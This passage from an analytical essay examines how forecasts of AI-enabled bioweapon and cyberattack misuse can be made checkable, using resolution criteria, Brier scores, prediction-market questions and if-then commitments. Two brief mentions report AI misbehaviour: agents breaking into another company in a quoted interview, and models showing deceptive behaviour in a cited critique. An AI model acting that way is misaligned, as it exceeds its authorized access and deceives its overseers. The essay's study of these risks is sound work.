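Grace's calculation also depends on who bears the harm. The shepherd's neighbours have to climb the hill each time he shouts, and they do not own the sheep. If an attack would be only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. At a 5% chance, the shepherd is right to shout, but his neighbours are right to stay at home. Similarly, a developer that wrongly warns of bioweapons may lose little, while a researcher who depends on open models could lose a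 great deal if a government bans them in response.

Grace's argument defends predictions of attacks better than predictions of what models can do. Attacks would be rare even if the warnings were right, but a model can have a capability without anyone deciding to use it. Her argument would cover Amodei's 2023 forecast only if by "substantial risk" he meant a chance of something like 5%, and few senators would have understood the phrase that way.

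### Four tests of an honest "not yet"

People who say "not yet" after a date has passed, or after a claim about the present has proved false, should give a new date, because otherwise nothing can refute their warning. They should also say specifically what the models could not do. "The models weren't good enough" fits any outcome, but someone could check the claim that models gave novices the wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to join.

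They also need *independent evidence* that the condition was missing at the time. The absence of a catastrophe does not count, since that is what they are trying to explain, and a company that issued the warning should not be the only judge of its models. Finally, they should *lower their confidence after the miss*, by an amount that depends on the probability they gave before. Tetlock's hedgehogs show how easily people can admit that something went wrong and still keep nearly all of their old confidence.

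The table applies these tests to anyone who uses "not yet" to defend the biological warnings of 2023.

| Warning | New date | Missing condition | Independent evidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models will fill in all the missing pieces | None, only "soon" | Reliable help with the difficult steps | Yes, up to mid-2025 | Cannot tell, because he gave no probability |
| Alstott: existing models can assist attacks that would cause pandemics | None | None, because he said models could already do it | Yes, from RAND's 2024 study of planning | A defender has to withdraw the claim about 2023 |
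| Soice and colleagues: chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | Never had one | A known virus that is both within reach and likely to cause a pandemic | Mainly their own judgement | No date to miss |
| Gopal and colleagues: open weights will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons | Never had one | An open model that is capable enough | Mainly their own exercise with Llama 2 | No date to miss |
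| Matheny: AI could help design pathogens worse than natural ones | Never had one | Tools that can design a new virus | Yes, from the US National Academies in March 2025 | No date to miss |

Alstott's claim is the hardest to defend by saying "not yet", because anyone who does so agrees with his critics about 2023, unless he meant only that AI could give minor help.

Three of the warnings set no date for the danger, so whether they can be refuted depends mostly on whether they named a missing condition. Soice and colleagues did this best, though their condition is about virology. If somebody identified a suitable virus tomorrow and chatbots still could not help beginners obtain it, that would count against their warning. Matheny's condition is also becoming easier to check, now that scientists have used AI to compose working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

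Amodei's warning has the best evidence for the early years. In 2023 he told the Senate that models supplied difficult steps only "incompletely and unreliably", so he had stated the missing condition before anyone needed to explain why the harm hadn't occurred. The RAND and Active Site trials support him, but only up to the start of his two-to-three-year period.

Researchers would need a laboratory trial with the models of 2026 to judge the period Amodei's forecast covered. Anyone who still defends him by saying "not yet" has to accept that his date was too early. If they think his forecast came true, they should stop saying "not yet" about the capability and explain why no attack has followed.

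## How to write a misuse warning that can be checked

People apply the four tests of an honest "not yet" after a date has passed, when the forecaster already has something to defend. Forecasters can avoid much of that argument by writing *resolution criteria* in advance, which are rules that set what evidence by what date will count as the forecast coming true or failing. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained why people leave these criteria out. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are valuable even when each is unlikely.

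### The seven parts

To make a warning such as "AI will soon help terrorists make bioweapons" checkable, the speaker first has to choose an *event*. "Help" could mean a capability, such as a chatbot explaining a laboratory method well, or a harm, such as an attacker using its advice to cause an epidemic. Years may separate the two, so a speaker who means both should write two forecasts. It helps if the event leaves a public record. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* follows a prediction that an AI-driven cyberattack will trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. Anyone can check whether such a debate took place, although the debate would show how alarmed diplomats were, not how much damage the attack did.

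The *date* should be a specific day, and the speaker should say what has to happen by then. Active Site ran its laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. If a forecast about that trial had set a deadline of December 2025, people could have argued over whether the trial had to be run or published by then. The *probability* can be a number or a phrase with a published range, like those on the British government's scale.

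The *baseline* could be what similar people achieve with a search engine, or the number of attacks expected without AI. The *judge* decides whether the event happened, and should be someone who did not issue the warning and has nothing to sell. The judge also needs a rule for unclear evidence. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers pandemics in people, animals or plants before 2030, and its forecasters put the chance at 7% in late 2025. The organisers expect that genetic evidence may be inconclusive, so they will count an event if reputable sources find it "highly likely" that bioengineering caused it.

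A warning needs a resolution rule that matches its question, as well as a named judge. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, is about "high-school educated people". It can resolve as "yes" if any of several bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, states that AI has materially lowered barriers for "non-expert individuals". That group could include biology graduates, so the question could resolve as "yes" even if people who left education after high school had gained nothing.

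The speaker should also state which safeguards the forecast assumes. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that has the same weights as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. A forecast that OpenAI's best model would score at least 70% by November 2026 would therefore have been true of GPT-Rosalind-6 but false of Astra.

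Finally, the speaker should list *earlier signs*, events to expect before the predicted harm if the warning is right. If they don't appear, the speaker can lower the probability without waiting for the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied how to choose such signs, using a method it calls conditional trees, which identifies the questions that experts find most informative about a later catastrophe. One of these questions is Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*.

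### Amodei's forecast, rewritten

Amodei's 2023 forecast already included a time period and an assumption about safeguards. The italicized numbers below are illustrative, and he gave none of them.

| Part | In Amodei's testimony | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Models can "fill in all the missing pieces" | One model gives correct, usable answers on every step of a sealed list, in at least *nine of ten* attempts |
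| Date | "2-3 years" | The developer has finished the model by 25 July 2026 |
| Probability | "A substantial risk" | *30%* |
| Baseline | Google and textbooks | The list omits any step that *one in five* biology graduates can solve in *a week* with the internet |
| Judge | None | Government biodefence scientists with no ties to Anthropic |
| Safeguards | None in place | Refusals and filters switched off |
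| Earlier signs | None with a date | A model manages *half* the steps by July 2025 |

This version covers only Amodei's claim that models would supply knowledge. Testing whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory requires a separate forecast.

Harm, which Amodei did not predict, also needs a forecast that can be checked. For example, a forecast could give a 2% chance that, by 25 July 2029, an attacker with no professional training in biology will kill at least 100 people with a pathogen, and that investigators will find that a model supplied a step the attacker could not have managed without it. The absence of such an attack in 2026 does not resolve that forecast, because its deadline is in 2029.

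The deadline for the capability forecast has passed, but as of November 2026 the forecast is unresolved because nobody gave an outside judge a sealed list in 2023. The nearest evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic considers its threshold for help with known weapons "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, which met the deadline, but a model can cross that threshold by giving significant help without supplying every missing step. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" in biology, one level below "Critical", after it passed the marks for High in three of four evaluations. That model came out three months too late to count, and according to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

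Judges can still settle a capability forecast after its deadline if the developer keeps the old model. For example, Anthropic could give a judge the steps it studied in 2023, and scientists could try them next year on Mythos Preview with the safeguards off. The result would still show what a model from April 2026 could do. A newly written list of steps would be less convincing, because critics could reasonably suspect that someone had chosen the steps to get the result they wanted.

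### The NCSC's judgement, rewritten

The NCSC judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Volume and impact need separate forecasts. Here is one for volume, again with illustrative numbers in italics.

| Part | In the NCSC's assessment | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI increases the volume of attacks | At least *121* serious attacks on British organisations in a year, with AI essential to at least *11* of them |
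| Date | "Over the next two years" | The year to 24 January 2026 |
| Probability | "Almost certainly" | 95% |
| Baseline | None | *100* attacks in the year to January 2024, growing by about *5%* a year to *110* |
| Judge | None | An outside panel with access to the case files |
| Safeguards and other assumptions | No significant breakthrough in AI; defenders' use of AI offsets some of the threat; nothing about models' safeguards | Leading models refuse to write malware; the forecast is void if AI makes a breakthrough that meets a definition written in advance |
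| Earlier signs | More frequent, complex and damaging attacks | AI essential to at least *5* attacks in the year to January 2025 |

"Essential" means that the attack would have failed, or would not have happened, without AI. The forecast needs both the total number of attacks and the number for which AI was essential. A new gang using old methods could bring the total to 121, and 11 attacks that depended on AI might only have replaced 11 others. The NCSC might not have been 95% sure of a forecast this specific, and its readers would have benefited from knowing that.

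Its capability judgements belong in separate forecasts. For instance, researchers could test its claim that AI would not help novices move through a network by giving two groups of novices the same practice network and letting only one group use a model.

The deadline for the rewritten forecast passed in January 2026, and public evidence is not enough to tell whether the forecast was right. Anthropic's cases from August and September 2025 show that some attackers were relying heavily on AI by then, but neither those cases nor official ransomware figures show whether there were 11 such attacks in Britain. This gap is harder to fill than the one in biology, because investigators who did not look for signs of AI at the time may have nothing left to examine.

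### The Brier score

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast's probability was from what happened. Once the forecast has resolved, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the probability. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast | Outcome | Calculation | Score |
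|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | (1 − 0.9)² | 0.01 |
| 60% | Did not happen | (0 − 0.6)² | 0.36 |
| 10% | Did not happen | (0 − 0.1)² | 0.01 |

The average is about 0.13, which is better than the 0.25 that someone would always get by answering 50% to everything. Forecasters can also expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If you believe an event has a 30% chance, you should expect a score of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%. On the rewritten forecasts, Amodei would score 0.09 for an eventual "no" and the NCSC would score 0.90, because the NCSC claimed to be much surer.

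Scores mean very little for one rare event. If nothing happens, a person who said 0% gets a perfect score, and a person who said 5% gets 0.0025. Suppose three people each answer 100 separate questions about possible attacks, always with the same probability:

| Attacks in 100 questions | Always says 0% | Always says 1% | Always says 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| One | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0115 |
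| Five | 0.0500 | 0.0491 | 0.0475 |

If each of the 100 attacks has a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% probability that none happens, and then the person who denied all danger gets the best score. Even if one attack happens, the most accurate forecaster's score is better by only 0.0001.

Forecasters therefore need many related questions, and most should be about outcomes more common than a catastrophe, such as the result of a laboratory trial or the number of misuse attempts that developers block. The questions must also be separate, because ten questions that a single pandemic would turn to "yes" amount to little more than one test.

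*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) reports that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, builds track records from scores and gives its most accurate forecasters more weight in its combined prediction. But a good record on easy-to-score questions may not carry over to the important ones. In 2025, experts underestimated how well models would score on a virology test and overestimated how well novices with chatbots would do in the laboratory.

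### What people have tried

In December 2023 an independent researcher proposed regular, public measurements in *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*. Each model would get at least two scores, one for technical ability without safety measures interfering and one for how well those measures worked. Most questions would be about harmless organisms, such as a close relative of the plague bacterium. These questions would be less likely to trigger refusals, and a leaked test would not contain a recipe. The researcher counted 89 pathogens to cover, taken from government export-control lists.

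Repeating this on each new model would have provided the trend that was missing from Anthropic's October 2024 update. The report card can supply the earlier signs for a warning, but it cannot replace one because it sets no date or probability for an attack. Ho and Berg found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests, so the report card would also have needed frequent replacement.

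SecureBio now runs something close to the safeguards half of the report card. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests in which models are given 542 prompts, some they should refuse and some they should answer. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A forecast that assumes "current safeguards" therefore has to give the date of the safeguards it means.

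Another forecaster, writing in the second half of 2025, gave median dates for four levels of help with biological weapons, meaning dates by which each level had a 50% chance of being reached. The forecaster thought that models could already give experts basic support, and would give it to novices by late 2025, help experts develop novel weapons by late 2026, and help novices do so by early 2028. The second and third levels match developers' own thresholds, so they are easy to look up, but the developers judge whether they have been reached. The late 2025 date was several months too late if one counts Anthropic's precautionary judgement of May 2025, or a few months too early if one counts its April 2026 judgement that the threshold was "likely crossed". A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, since someone nearly certain of late 2025 and someone who would accept any year up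 to 2035 can give the same median.

Metaculus has asked its users about AI-enabled attacks since 2023. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) required an attack before 2025 that used language models "in some important way". It resolved as "no", with a final forecast of 0.4%. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) set a harder condition, a disaster "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. It also resolved as "no", with a final forecast of 0.5%.

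Those final figures make the forecasters look better than they were, because "no" is an easy forecast in the last week of December. Metaculus's baseline score covers the whole life of a question. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0, and one who is certain of the right answer throughout scores 100. The community scored 95.1 on the infrastructure question but only 16.2 on the other (Metaculus), which suggests that for much of the time it thought a major attack with language models was quite likely. The probability on the day of the warning is therefore a better check on an old forecast than the final probability.

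A vague term also made a 2025 forecast hard to check. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) had a deadline of 31 December 2025, and three forecasters put the chance at 19%. That September, GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI clearly played an important causal role, but people could argue indefinitely about whether the attack was "large-scale".

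### A survey with a definition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as one that caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the experts gave such an outcome an average probability of 12% by late 2030 if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk, and 21% if they added nothing to what they already did.

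The survey specifies an event, a date, probabilities and two assumptions about safeguards, which is more than almost any warning of 2023 did. It would still be hard to resolve. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, and so would a pandemic, so experts could be scored as right even if they had worried about something else. Saeri and colleagues describe "pragmatic" efforts only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If governments do a little by 2030, nobody can tell whether to score the 12% or the 21%. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

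The estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and left out the routes to catastrophe that involve no deaths.

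### Forecasters who graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop, in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the story predicted. At that pace, the group calculated, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which the story put in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Readers could check how much the group revised its forecast after the miss, which was seldom possible with the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs.

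The group's prediction about bioweapons shows the limits of grading your own forecasts. Its story described a model in late 2025 that could give terrorists "substantial help" in designing such weapons. The group judged this "on track" because OpenAI had raised its rating to High and Anthropic had activated ASL-3. Both companies had acted because they could not rule the danger out, so the grade rests on the companies' uncertainty. Active Site published its trial the same month and found little sign that models from mid-2025 helped novices much. An outside judge might have graded the prediction "unclear".

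Even the numerical grade depends on choices. The authors averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want these to dominate. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. One reader objected to a grade for the prediction that developers would update models "frequently", because the story never defined the word.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, has also been wrong about misuse. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he predicted in 2021 that AI-generated propaganda would rise within five years, and it did not. Few people remember this as a false alarm, perhaps because he made many other predictions with dates at the same time and most of them came true.

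### "In the next year"

In September 2026 Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, gave a warning with a deadline of September 2027. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, he said his side was anticipating "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". He said there could also be another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year".

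He gave a period, which most people don't do in an interview. But it is unclear whether the period applies to both the "Mythos moment", which sounds like a capability, and a bioweapon incident, which is a harm. He said "potentially" about the incidents, which could mean 2% or 40%. He did not say how many people an incident must hurt to be "societal-scale", whether AI must have helped to cause it, who would decide, or whether he assumed that developers' filters would keep working. If September 2027 arrives without an incident, his critics and defenders will disagree about whether he was wrong, because he said "potentially". He could prevent this now by naming a number of casualties and a probability.

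### Commitments that need no date

Governments and developers can also prepare without agreeing on when the danger will come. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described promises to have specific protections ready if a model gains a given capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could then release the model only in a way that reliably kept determined people from getting that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

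People can sign this commitment whether they expect the capability next year or never. Those who expect it never to arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment can't be premature because it contains no prediction, but it can be too weak, or its author can break it. It avoids only the argument about timing, and still needs a precise event, a baseline and a judge.

Karnofsky also suggested an experiment that needs no future model. Novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with a human expert answering their questions by text, as a perfect chatbot might, and some without. If the expert's messages made little difference, better chatbots probably would not help much either, and warnings about novices would look wrong rather than early. If the messages helped a lot, researchers would know which steps to test in real models. The result would not be conclusive,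 because a human expert gets tired, unlike a model, but researchers could have it years before any model has the capability.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition while development continues. Nobody made those commitments, and it is easy in hindsight to choose conditions that models have already met. The criticism still shows why a commitment should be public and hard to edit. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons would have caused less suspicion if an outside body had approved it.

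### Obstacles to checking

Some of the evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic could not publish its list of difficult steps, and the NCSC drew on classified intelligence. Forecasters in this position could still give the evidence to a judge when they issue the warning, and publish the rule the judge will apply. The public then has to trust the judge, but that is easier than trusting the forecaster. Ethics also limits what can be checked. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times that "you can't test biology end to end", because no one can ethically test whether a person succeeds in building a bioweapon. Every capability forecast in biology will have to use harmless substitutes, and people will dispute how good those substitutes are.

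A warning may also lead people to prevent what it predicts. The best way to handle this is to give two probabilities, one with named safeguards and one without, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its survey on biological risk. Forecasters can also make a separate prediction about attempted misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes research that "could have led to biological weapons", and a judge with access to the accounts could decide how many such cases were serious. But companies find more attempts when they look harder, so the count needs a baseline too.

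Attribution is difficult because investigators must establish first who carried out an attack and then whether a model made a difference. On the first question, Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* cites a finding by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that "we are still not fully ready" to attribute the next biological attack. On the second, if the attacker used a company's chatbot, the company may have the conversations, but if the attacker ran an open model on a private computer and destroyed the disk, there may be no evidence to find. A rule that demands proof might therefore never resolve. A rule like RAND's, which accepts "highly likely", avoids that problem but will sometimes give the wrong answer.

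The last obstacle is that people who give dates often suffer for it. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project had to publish a post correcting misunderstandings about how its dates had changed, a problem that forecasters who said only "soon" did not face. Forecasters can protect themselves a little by spreading the probability over several dates, such as 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so that no single year is taken as the prediction. Listeners can do more by asking for specifics. A senator who is told of "a substantial risk" can ask the witness for a number, a date and the name of someone else who will judge whether the prediction came true, and can treat a refusal as a reason to discount the warning.
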